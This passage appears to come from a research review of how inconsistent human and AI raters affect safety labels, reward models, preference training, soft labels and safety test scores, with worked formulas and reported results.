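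Self-review may be especially poor at finding indeterminate cases. When Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data, they found that the odds of annotators rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items than on others. This makes sense if an ambiguous item offers a decent reason for either label, because annotators could then defend whichever one they had chosen. A better test would show people a good reason for each label and ask whether they accept both.

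A similar review of toxic comment labels suggests that much apparent disagreement isn't real. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators compared their answers and sorted the differences into errors, subjective disagreements and answers that could both be correct. They originally gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted a comment differently. These results depend on annotators being able to tell an error from a difference of opinion.

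### One correct answer per group

Some methods separate opinion from error without asking annotators further questions. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that assumes each group of annotators, such as an age group, has one correct label for each item. It also assumes that annotators give their group's label when they are trying to, and otherwise pick a label at random, each with their own probabilities. The model estimates each group's label and how often each annotator departs from it.

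Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on simulated annotators who behaved as it assumes. It recovered the minority's labels much better than older methods that allow only one correct answer per item. Its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method. The model needed a lot of data for small groups. With five labels per item, it was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group of 10%, even 15 labels per item weren't enough to reach that accuracy.

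The researchers then used real ratings to train classifiers that predicted how different groups would label new texts. For politeness, the model's labels led to better predictions than majority voting or the original labels when the groups were based on age, education or gender, but not race. For offensiveness, which is closer to harm, the model's labels made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues found that the ratings of many difficult texts depended on sarcasm or on whether a person minds swearing, which the demographic groups didn't capture.

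The model treats any label that differs from the group's as noise. A woman who consistently finds a joke harmless when most women in the dataset find it offensive will look unreliable, and an item that splits the group evenly will still get a single "correct" label. Having the same annotators label some items again would show how many of the discarded labels are steady minority views.

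## How unstable labels affect trained models

These methods can't correct most preference data, because only one person compared each pair of replies, and only once. Developers train on the labels anyway. The damage from flipped labels depends on how many there are, which cases they fall on, and whether they mostly flip in the same direction.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each reply a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney researchers also used, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

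P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities best fit the raters' choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this amounts to a logistic regression on score differences, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

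Now suppose that each answer has a chance e of being flipped. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the rate that the developer observes as

observed rate = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If P is 0.9 and e is 0.15, the observed rate is 0.78, and the learned gap shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.3. A true tie stays a tie, because 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5. The replies keep their order, but large gaps shrink most. A gap of 4 falls to 1.6, and no learned gap can exceed about 1.7. If raters compare both a careless reply and a dangerous one with the same safe reply, the dangerous one may therefore score only slightly lower than the careless one.

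This calculation doesn't apply to every changed answer, because P is a probability and already allows for some variation. If someone picks A nine times in ten because the choice is fairly close, the Bradley-Terry model correctly treats that as a modest gap. Scores shrink as described only when answers also flip on clear cases, as they would with wrong clicks. People choosing between kidney patients were about 99% stable on easy pairs, which means the model already allows for much of their instability.

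*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this milder kind of noise by drawing simulated labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Although 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, the scaling trend the paper had found with clean labels still held, though a little less tightly. The paper suggests that noisy labels simply require more comparisons. When two options are close, a flip rate of e multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2e, so a developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to measure it equally well. At a flip rate of 15%, that is about twice as many.

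### A weaker signal or a shifted boundary

Even when replies keep their order, smaller gaps between their scores can change what a chatbot does. Training rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, and β sets the weight of that penalty. In the ideal solution that Xu and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of the better reply over the worse one by exp(gap / β). With β at 1, the true gap in the example would multiply those odds by 9, but the shrunken gap multiplies them by only 3.5. The developer could lower β to compensate. But if the developer adds safety scores to helpfulness scores, and the safety labels are noisier, the balance will still shift towards helpfulness.

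Errors that lean one way shift a classifier's threshold, unlike random flips. A classifier might be meant to block a post when most people would call it harmful. If labels flip at random, a post that 50% of people would call harmful still gets harmful labels 50% of the time, so the threshold doesn't change. If raters instead overlook harm 15% of the time and never see harm where there is none, a post that a share P of people would call harmful is labeled harmful only 0.85P of the time. The classifier then blocks a post only when at least 59% of people would call it harmful.

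Random flips can also move the boundary when the cut-off isn't 50%. A cautious developer might block any post that at least 20% of raters call harmful. With a 15% flip rate, a post that only 7% of people really consider harmful will reach 20%, so the filter will be stricter than the developer intended.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) shows how damaging one-sided errors can be. When an automatic filter passed many more harmful examples as safe, the model trained on the remaining data lost most of its score on a safety test. However, these errors came from a deliberate attack on the filter rather than from ordinary lapses in a person's judgement.

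The repeat studies of human judgement mainly support the weaker-signal account. Most of the change in dilemma ratings was temporary, and the kidney choices changed mostly on close cases. But two rounds of labels can't rule out a lean. If raters overlook harm equally often in both rounds, about as many labels will change from "harmful" to "harmless" as the other way, so comparing the rounds won't reveal the lean. Detecting it takes three or more answers per item, or a trustworthy reference. It is also unclear whether inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest.

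When new annotators or an AI model relabel a safety dataset, whether the original labels look too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the dataset. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and matched the original label on 72.5%. They moved 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the changes were nearly balanced. In *Protect* (2025), an AI model relabelled a safety dataset and changed about 21% of its labels, mostly because the original labels were too strict and wrongly marked acceptable items as failing.

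### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Nearly all experiments on label noise use artificial flips. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped a share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of chatbot replies, and trained two small reward models on the result. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies shrank more, halving at 16% swaps for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. These results roughly agree with the formula above, by which very small gaps should halve at 25% swaps and a gap of 2.2 should halve at 19%.

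A model's choices can change a good deal while its accuracy stays nearly the same. With 10% of the labels swapped, the noisy model chose a different winner from the clean model in 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy barely changed, nearly as many of those differences must have been towards the human label as away from it. Some would also have appeared if Wu had retrained the clean model from a new random starting point.

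The noisy models also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Random noise therefore weakened the signal and also led the model to partly replace it with length, which was easy to learn.

To see whether this matters in use, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. The noisier the labels, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and the improvement disappeared when 50% of the labels were swapped. Each model trained on noisy labels still gave its own picks higher scores as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen nothing wrong. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, which makes any departure from that model look like a loss.

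Wu also compared swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps and the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the closest pairs did far more damage and nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Wu reversed every one of those pairs, which teaches the model consistent but wrong preferences. Human judgements are also least stable on close calls, but someone who wavers over a tie gives each answer about half the time, which teaches the model no preference. The result therefore doesn't show that human instability is especially harmful.

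In a human experiment reported in the same paper, fifty people chose between replies and explained their choices. On some trials, the screen then showed them the reply they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and 91% of the time they didn't object. This suggests that people are often unsure why they chose a reply, or even which one they chose. But the switch came after the choice, so the results don't show how many labels would have changed on a retest or provide a realistic flip rate for the training runs.

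Safety comparisons may tolerate random noise better than other kinds. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

| Random noise in training labels | Average accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 48.0% |

The average without added noise was 84.3%. Since 100% noise produced roughly chance accuracy and not a reversed model, the noise percentages seem to count labels replaced at random, some of which would still have been right. In a two-way choice, 25% noise would flip about 12.5% of the labels. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. That is plausible if most of the test pairs contained an obviously safe reply and an obviously unsafe one, but then the result is weak evidence about borderline requests.

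### Robust losses and label smoothing

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry formula. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, randomly flipped labels in 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI judgements, and trained a small chatbot on them. Another AI model then compared its replies with those of a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

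| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust loss with known flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The robust loss subtracts the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

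robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the label as given − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 15%, the robust loss is 1.21 times the ordinary loss minus 0.21 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over many flips, it equals the loss the developer would have calculated from clean labels. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information and the denominator in the formula for the robust loss is zero. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the robust loss recovered 3.5 of the 4.1 points lost at 10% flips, but only 5.5 of the 15.5 lost at 30%.

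In this example, label smoothing worsens the effect of the flipped labels instead of undoing it. Smoothing trains the model as if each label had a chance e of being wrong, to keep the model from becoming too confident in any one label. The flips have already lowered the observed rate from 0.90 to 0.78, and smoothing lowers it again to about 0.70, which shrinks the gap from 1.3 to 0.8.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues' own method) look for individual labels that the partly trained model contradicts, then give them less weight or reverse them. Both did better than ordinary DPO on clean labels, even when nobody had flipped any labels (53.8% and 52.8%), so some of their advantage can't come from repairing the added noise. They may have been correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or just training more gently.

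RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can do well on close calls with one label per comparison. Even if we knew the true score gap, and a flip were as likely as not, the best possible guess about whether a label had been flipped would be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(gap))

This is 10% for a gap of 2.2 and 50% for a tie. Software is therefore least able to spot a flip in the comparisons where people waver most.

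Xu and colleagues tested label flips that depended on features of the replies, such as their length. At a 40% flip rate, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO correctly predicted 65.0% of clean test preferences, compared with 78.9% when trained with their own method, which learns which comparisons are likely to be flipped. The comparison favours their method because they generated the flips with the same type of statistical model that it uses to find them. Human errors might follow such a pattern if long replies tire raters, but there may be no pattern in the text to find if a rater changes an answer because a different reason came to mind.

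### Estimating the noise, filtering and asking again

To use a robust loss, developers need a flip rate, which they often estimate from disagreement between raters. *When annotators disagree* estimates it this way, assuming that all annotators make errors independently and at the same rate, and that each item has one true label. For two equally common labels, its method reduces to the flip-rate formula from the first section, with between-person agreement in place of within-person agreement.

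In the bilingual hate speech study, within-person agreement of 74.5% implies a flip rate of 15%, but substituting between-person agreement of 64.2% raises the estimate to 23%. The extra 8 points come from people who hold different views. If a developer used 23% to correct an observed share of 78%, the corrected share would be 103%. In practice, the developer would cap that at 100% and erase a real minority.

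Filtering has a similar weakness. Some methods discard items that a model finds hard to learn, assuming their labels are wrong. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers of toxic and hateful text were less confident on items where annotators disagreed, with correlations between confidence and agreement of 0.37 to 0.45 in three datasets. Discarding low-confidence items would therefore remove many contested cases along with the mislabelled ones, leaving the classifier fewer borderline examples to learn from.

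Repeated labelling can separate the two, but it is an inefficient way to reduce noise. The majority of three answers flips only 6% of the time, but it gives only about half as much information about close calls as single answers about three different pairs (0.88² against 3 × 0.70²). A developer would usually do better to label new pairs and repeat only a small sample to measure the flip rate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using such duplicates to monitor preference annotators. None of the training experiments described here tested how much a model improves when its raters answer more than once.

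### From a wavering rater to a model's behaviour

No study appears to have measured how often the same people change their safety judgements and then traced the effect on the behaviour of a model trained on those judgements. The retest studies did not train models, and the training experiments used labels flipped by a computer. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

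*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to testing how unstable labels affect trained models, because it used real repeat judgements to decide which comparisons to learn from. But the comparisons weren't about safety, and the researchers haven't yet used the reward model to train an assistant. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) also has participants repeat their judgements, on 20 of 1,800 scenarios, and gives more weight to the answers of those who are more consistent. But it uses the weighted answers to build a benchmark for robots, not a training set.

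The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could have the same raters judge the same safety comparisons twice, a few weeks apart, and train one chatbot on each round of judgements. They would then count the requests that one chatbot refuses and the other answers. To estimate how much of that difference would arise even with identical labels, they could compare two chatbots trained on the same round from different random starting points.

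### The ceiling on safety test scores

Flipped labels also affect the tests. If a test uses one label per item and each label has a 15% chance of being a flip, a model that predicts every rater's primary label will score 85%. More generally, a model that predicts a share a of the primary labels can expect to score

0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.70a

A real improvement of two points will therefore show up as 1.4 points. Random label flips shrink the differences between models but don't change their ranking if the test is large enough.

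Retest agreement can be lower than this ceiling because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a test score compares a prediction with only one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compares its model's 72.8% accuracy with the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated. Depending on how evenly the flips are spread across items, 73.9% agreement is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 73.9% to 85%, so the model could be about 1 to 12 points below it.

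The 85% figure doesn't apply to every test either. Merging several people's labels raises the ceiling, and so does choosing clear-cut items. A model can also score above the ceiling by learning the labellers' mistakes, if those follow a pattern. For example, if labellers regularly miss threats phrased as jokes, a model that misses them too will outscore one that catches them. Unlike random flips, patterned mistakes can therefore rank the worse model first.

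Suppose a new classifier beats an old one by one point on 1,000 prompts, and the two disagree on 60 of them. The new one then matched the label on 35 of those and the old one on 25. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. A two-point lead would require a 40–20 split, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Both calculations assume the labels are correct. If each of the 60 labels has a 15% chance of being a flip, the flips alone give the lead a standard deviation of about half a point, and more if the disputed prompts are borderline.

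Reported gains are often this small. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a "small but consistent" gain of 0.5% from extra training on difficult examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two safety classifiers with average scores of 90.9 and 92.0 across seven tests, measured by F1, which combines missed harms with false alarms. The smaller classifier missed 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful, and its developers concluded that most of the apparent misses were errors in the tests. If they are right, roughly 5% or more of the "harmful" labels are wrong. An average over seven tests is steadier than a single result, but the share of disputed labels is still larger than the 1.1-point gap between the classifiers.

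The developers stood to benefit from that conclusion, and they reviewed only the classifier's apparent failures. They would have missed any wrong labels that the classifier matched, so this kind of review can only raise its score. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

A one-point lead on a single human-labelled test is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better. A two-point lead on a large test is probably not luck, but it may still mean that the model has learned the labellers' habits. Checking this would take few new labels, because only the prompts on which the two models disagree affect the lead. In the example, five new raters could judge all 60 of these prompts without knowing which model gave which answer, for a total of 300 labels.

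## Whether a model should learn one verdict or a range

If three of five new raters judge a disputed prompt harmful, the developer can record it as "harmful", which gives the model one verdict to learn, or as 60% harmful, which gives it a range of answers. It isn't obvious that a safety model should learn a range.

### The case for one verdict

A chatbot has to respond to every request in some way, and its users need to be able to predict how. A platform that removes a post today and leaves an identical one up tomorrow treats people unfairly, even if human raters would have been inconsistent in the same way.

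Matching a chatbot's refusal rate to the share of raters who call a request harmful would also be unsafe. If 60% of raters called a dangerous request harmful and the chatbot therefore refused it 60% of the time, a user who asked five times would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one answer.

Some of the spread deserves no weight because it comes from mistakes, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong box, which give no information about whether a post is harmful. Even in borderline cases, a fixed rule can be better than none. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful because drivers know what to expect, even though the exact number has no moral significance.

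### The case for keeping the spread

Training a model on majority verdicts makes it overconfident, and larger panels make this worse. Suppose that, for a large group of similar posts, each rater has a 60% chance of calling any given post harmful. The majority will call 68% of the posts harmful with five raters per post, and 98% with 101 raters. A model trained on the larger panel's verdicts learns that such posts are almost certainly harmful, although two in five individual ratings were "not harmful". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues on similar grounds that models should be trained on the spread of labels, and that the majority label distorts it.

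The spread of votes also shows which cases are borderline. Under majority voting, a death threat gets the same label as a sarcastic remark that only three of five raters called harmful. A developer who kept the votes can send such remarks to a human reviewer or rewrite the part of the policy that covers them. The developer can also apply a strict cut-off to the same estimates for a children's game and a loose one for a research archive, without relabelling the data.

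These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about how a model should act and the second about what it should learn before acting.

### Training on soft labels

The simplest way to keep the spread is to train on soft labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) sets this up with HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two chose "hate speech" and one chose "offensive", the target is 67% hate speech, 33% offensive and 0% normal. A common training loss for such targets is

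loss = −sum over labels of (share of raters who chose it × log of the model's probability for it)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' shares. It is also the average of the losses from each rater's label, so a developer gets much the same effect by training on every label without merging them. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which these two simple methods did better than more complex ones.

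A soft label for a single post is very rough. If each rater has a 60% chance of calling a post harmful, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time. Training on soft labels therefore relies on the model averaging over many similar posts.

Soft labels seem to help on borderline items. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studied arguments with unstated premises. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases, on which raters disagreed most, while a model trained on soft labels found 70.6%. The two models also used different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole difference. For harm, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared models that rated the severity of cyberbullying in 9,553 comments with five labels each. The model trained on the spread of labels predicted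 that spread better than the baselines, even after the researchers adjusted every model's probabilities in the same way.

Results like this are useful for predicting how people will answer. But they don't show that a model trained to predict the spread of answers is a better judge of harm, since it should be better at the task it was trained on.

### Two posts with the same 60–40 split

A soft label usually comes from many people who each answered once, so it mixes disagreement between people with wavering within them. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that label variation comes from both, but a 60–40 split looks the same either way. Here are two invented posts:

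| | Joke about a religious ritual | Sarcastic remark to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls it harmful | 60% of raters always, 40% never | Every rater, 60% of the time |
| Soft label | 60% harmful | 60% harmful |
| Raters who repeat their label | 100% | 52% |
| What might help | Deciding whose view should count | More context or a clearer rule |

Raters have settled views on the joke, so the developer has to decide whether to give more weight to the people it is about, or whether to let communities set their own filters. Choosing different raters would change nothing for the remark, and a personal filter would be pointless because nobody has a settled preference. The developer could show raters the rest of the conversation. If they still waver, the case may have no settled answer, and it makes sense to mark it as borderline and pick a default.

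This matters because most of a split in labels can come from raters changing their own answers, as it did when Abercrombie and colleagues had crowdworkers label offensive texts twice. A soft label from those raters would mostly reflect these changes, though a reader would naturally take it to show disagreement between raters.

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) separate systematic causes of disagreement, such as a rater's values, from random ones, such as mistakes. In *Disagreement Matters*, Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023) define the truth about an item as the distribution of labels that a whole population of annotators would give it. They acknowledge that this definition ignores the fact that some annotators are almost certainly unreliable. Their model takes the annotator's identity as an input and predicts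 the full distribution. Its predictions were the best on three of six datasets, and a method that ignored who the annotators were did best on the other three.

By having people label a sample of items again, a developer could record both the share who call an item harmful and the share who repeat their answer, for each kind of item. The correction for flipped labels uses the same data to recover each person's usual answer, but here it is also worth keeping how often people change their answers.

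### Reward models that predict a spread

A soft label suits a classifier. For chatbot training, the equivalent is a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed two versions. One spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. The other predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and turns them into a preference:

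P(rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large σ means that something missing from the data affects how people judge the reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, and it can be the rater's identity, the instructions, the day of the week or plain noise. The model therefore inherits the ambiguity of soft labels, since a wide spread doesn't reveal which of these caused it.

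They also prove that an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons ranks replies by how often they win, without accounting for how much is at stake. If 70% of raters slightly prefer a detailed answer and 30% consider it seriously dangerous, the comparisons record only that the answer won 70% to 30%.

Their main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers did not tell the reward models which standard applied to each comparison. They then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

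| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread made results worse until the researchers used it cautiously, judging each reply by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. For example, one reply might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −2.7, compared with about 0.3 for the second, so a cautious developer would choose the second. The experiment is encouraging about jailbreaks, but its hidden context was a difference in instructions, so it doesn't show that the method can detect people wavering over harm.

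Comparisons alone also provide little information about how wide the spread should be, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding coarse labels of a reply's quality, such as "good", "normal" and "bad", which set the scale.

A single mean and standard deviation can't represent two camps of raters, because a normal curve has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a score the way image generators produce a picture, by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step. Repeating this 32 times gives a spread of scores that can have several peaks. For helpfulness, the model predicted several peaks more often when people had given both low and high ratings (63.2% of replies)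 than when their ratings were within one point of each other (37.6%). The second figure is still high for replies on which people nearly agreed.

Wang and colleagues also let the model abstain. On comparisons of harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.5% when it skipped the 30% it was least sure about. By my calculation, it would have been right on about 63% of those it skipped, which is worse than on the rest but better than chance. When the model had to choose every time, penalising replies with a wide spread raised its accuracy on harmlessness by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. *DARC* (2026) applies a similar caution when a chatbot chooses between candidate replies, since a good average score can hide persistent failures for some groups.

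Raters may disagree less about harm than about helpfulness, which would leave a model less of a range to learn. In one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed, raters were unanimous about harmlessness on 87% of examples, but they took opposite sides about helpfulness on 43%. The likely reason is that most of the requests were innocuous, and raters would probably disagree much more about the harmlessness of borderline requests.

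### Choosing a jury

A developer can also model each rater instead of predicting a spread. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how every individual annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment. The person running the system then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators and predicts their ratings, then reports the typical outcome and how often other juries of the same make-up would have ruled differently.

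Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and 14% of the verdicts changed. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave everyone the same prediction.

The paper's objection to soft labels is that a developer needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many. A jury is well suited to the religious joke, where the answer depends on whose view counts. It doesn't help with the sarcastic remark, because if every annotator is answering almost at random, changing the jury will change the verdict only by chance. The 14% doesn't distinguish between these two situations. Even with a jury, the comment must either stay up or come down. But somebody has to choose the jury openly, whereas majority voting leaves the choice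 to whoever happened to sign up for the labelling work.

### Teaching a model to say that a case is contested

A model can also put the uncertainty into words. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give a label, a reason that mentions why people might disagree, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Training first put more weight on the label where raters agreed and more on the reason where they didn't. It then rewarded the model for matching its confidence to the share of raters who agreed with its label.

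A model trained only on majority labels missed the human split by an average of 19.6 percentage points on 3,057 test posts, each labelled as offensive or not by five people. It predicted splits near 0% or 100% for too many posts. The full method reduced the average error to 16.0 points and slightly raised accuracy, from 81.7% to 83.6%. The improvement carried over poorly to new tasks. A model trained in the same way on sarcasm missed the split on offensive posts by 22.8 points.

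The reference explanations may not give the raters' real reasons, because another AI model, GPT-4o, wrote them after seeing how the raters had voted, and the raters never said why they chose their labels. The researchers checked 500 of the explanations and found most of them plausible, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong. A chatbot trained this way might tell a user that people disagree about a joke because of their religious views, when in fact they were all unsure what it meant.

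### Written policies and graded replies

Developers can rely less on raters' verdicts by writing down what counts as harmful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends specific guidelines and labels for individual rules where safety is ambiguous. It also recommends calibration tasks and regular audits where raters' standards drift. Anthropic's Constitutional AI goes further by replacing many human labels with a model's own critiques, guided by written principles.

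*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI combined a written policy with graded replies in GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of these, o3, gave detailed figures for igniting a material used in fireworks when the question sounded technical, but refused to give the same figures when the question sounded more suspicious. With the newer method, OpenAI judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. For instance, it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not step-by-step instructions.

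During training, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. If a full answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, it earns 0.5. A general overview that scores 0.7 and 1.0 earns 0.7, so the model learns to give the overview. A doubtful case no longer has to end in either full compliance or a bare refusal.

OpenAI tested this on two models that differed only in their safety training. People who hadn't seen the company's policy rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the one trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also made milder mistakes than o3, although those two models differ in many other ways. On questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI was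 testing its own method, but the controlled comparison is good evidence that graded replies can make a model more helpful without making it less safe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction, keeping the decision to refuse but steering the wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Borderline cases remain under a policy. OpenAI's rule forbids replies that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and careful people could disagree about what "materially" covers, or change their own minds. A policy moves the hard judgements from thousands of raters to the few people who write it and the model that applies it. The judgements become more consistent and easier to inspect, but one mistaken judgement can affect every reply.

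The safety score also combines how clear a violation is with how severe it is. A middling score means a borderline violation of low severity, while a severe or clear violation gets 0. The right score is less obvious for a reply that might help someone build a biological weapon, which is both borderline and severe. A score of 0.5 would understate the danger.

### Model raters repeat themselves

Developers increasingly use AI models to apply these policies. A model can label the same item thousands of times, and the resulting consistency is easy to misread. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using twelve versions of the task and running each three times. The versions differed in whether the model judged the two categories together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether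 it had to state its confidence.

| What the researchers compared | Typical kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model, same version, run again | 0.91 |
| Same model, different version | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human raters | 0.54 |

All twelve versions were reasonable ways to set up the task, but the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and version. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The humans in *Annotation Sensitivity* had labelled the same tweets on five different screens, and the share they called hateful or offensive varied only about half as much. This comparison is imperfect because the human and model versions changed different things.

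A high retest score from a model therefore means something different from a high score from a person. When people repeat a label weeks later, their mood, memory and surroundings have changed. When a model is run again, the only difference may be random sampling. Varying the setup is a fairer equivalent of a human retest, and models do noticeably worse on that.

A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven models judge which of two replies was safer. Most gave the same verdict on a second run almost every time. But when the researchers added an apology to the start of one of two otherwise identical replies, GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic one safer. Using panels of several models reduced this problem but did not remove it. These models are now old, but running a biased judge again still only reproduces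 the bias.

### From a split judgement to a reply

A model can represent a case as uncertain and still act on it in a fixed, predictable way. It needs a rule that takes account of what is at stake. A simple one is to answer when

benefit of answering > chance that the answer is harmful × severity of the harm

Consider two requests with a 50% chance of being harmful. The numbers are invented and share one arbitrary scale.

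| Request | Benefit | Severity | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teasing birthday poem | 3 | 4 | 2 | Write it |
| Detailed steps for growing a dangerous virus | 3 | 300 | 150 | Withhold the steps |

The judgement is equally uncertain in both cases, but the poem is worth writing unless the chance of harm exceeds 75%, while the virus steps are worth giving only if it is below 1%. A graded reply helps with the virus request because the model can give a general account of laboratory safety instead of the steps. If that account has a benefit of 1 and would do harm of severity 1 at worst, a 50% chance of harm makes its expected harm at most 0.5, which is less than the benefit. The model would act the same way every time, so a user couldn't get a different reply by asking again.

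The 50% is the share of raters who call something harmful, not the chance that somebody gets hurt. Raters may be split on the virus because they don't know whether the steps would work. That is a question of fact, so the calculation makes sense once experts have estimated the chance. Raters may all agree about what the poem will do but disagree about whether mild embarrassment counts as harm, in which case there may be no fact whose probability the 50% could represent. The developer can still use the 50% as a weight, but that is a choice about whose judgements to respect.

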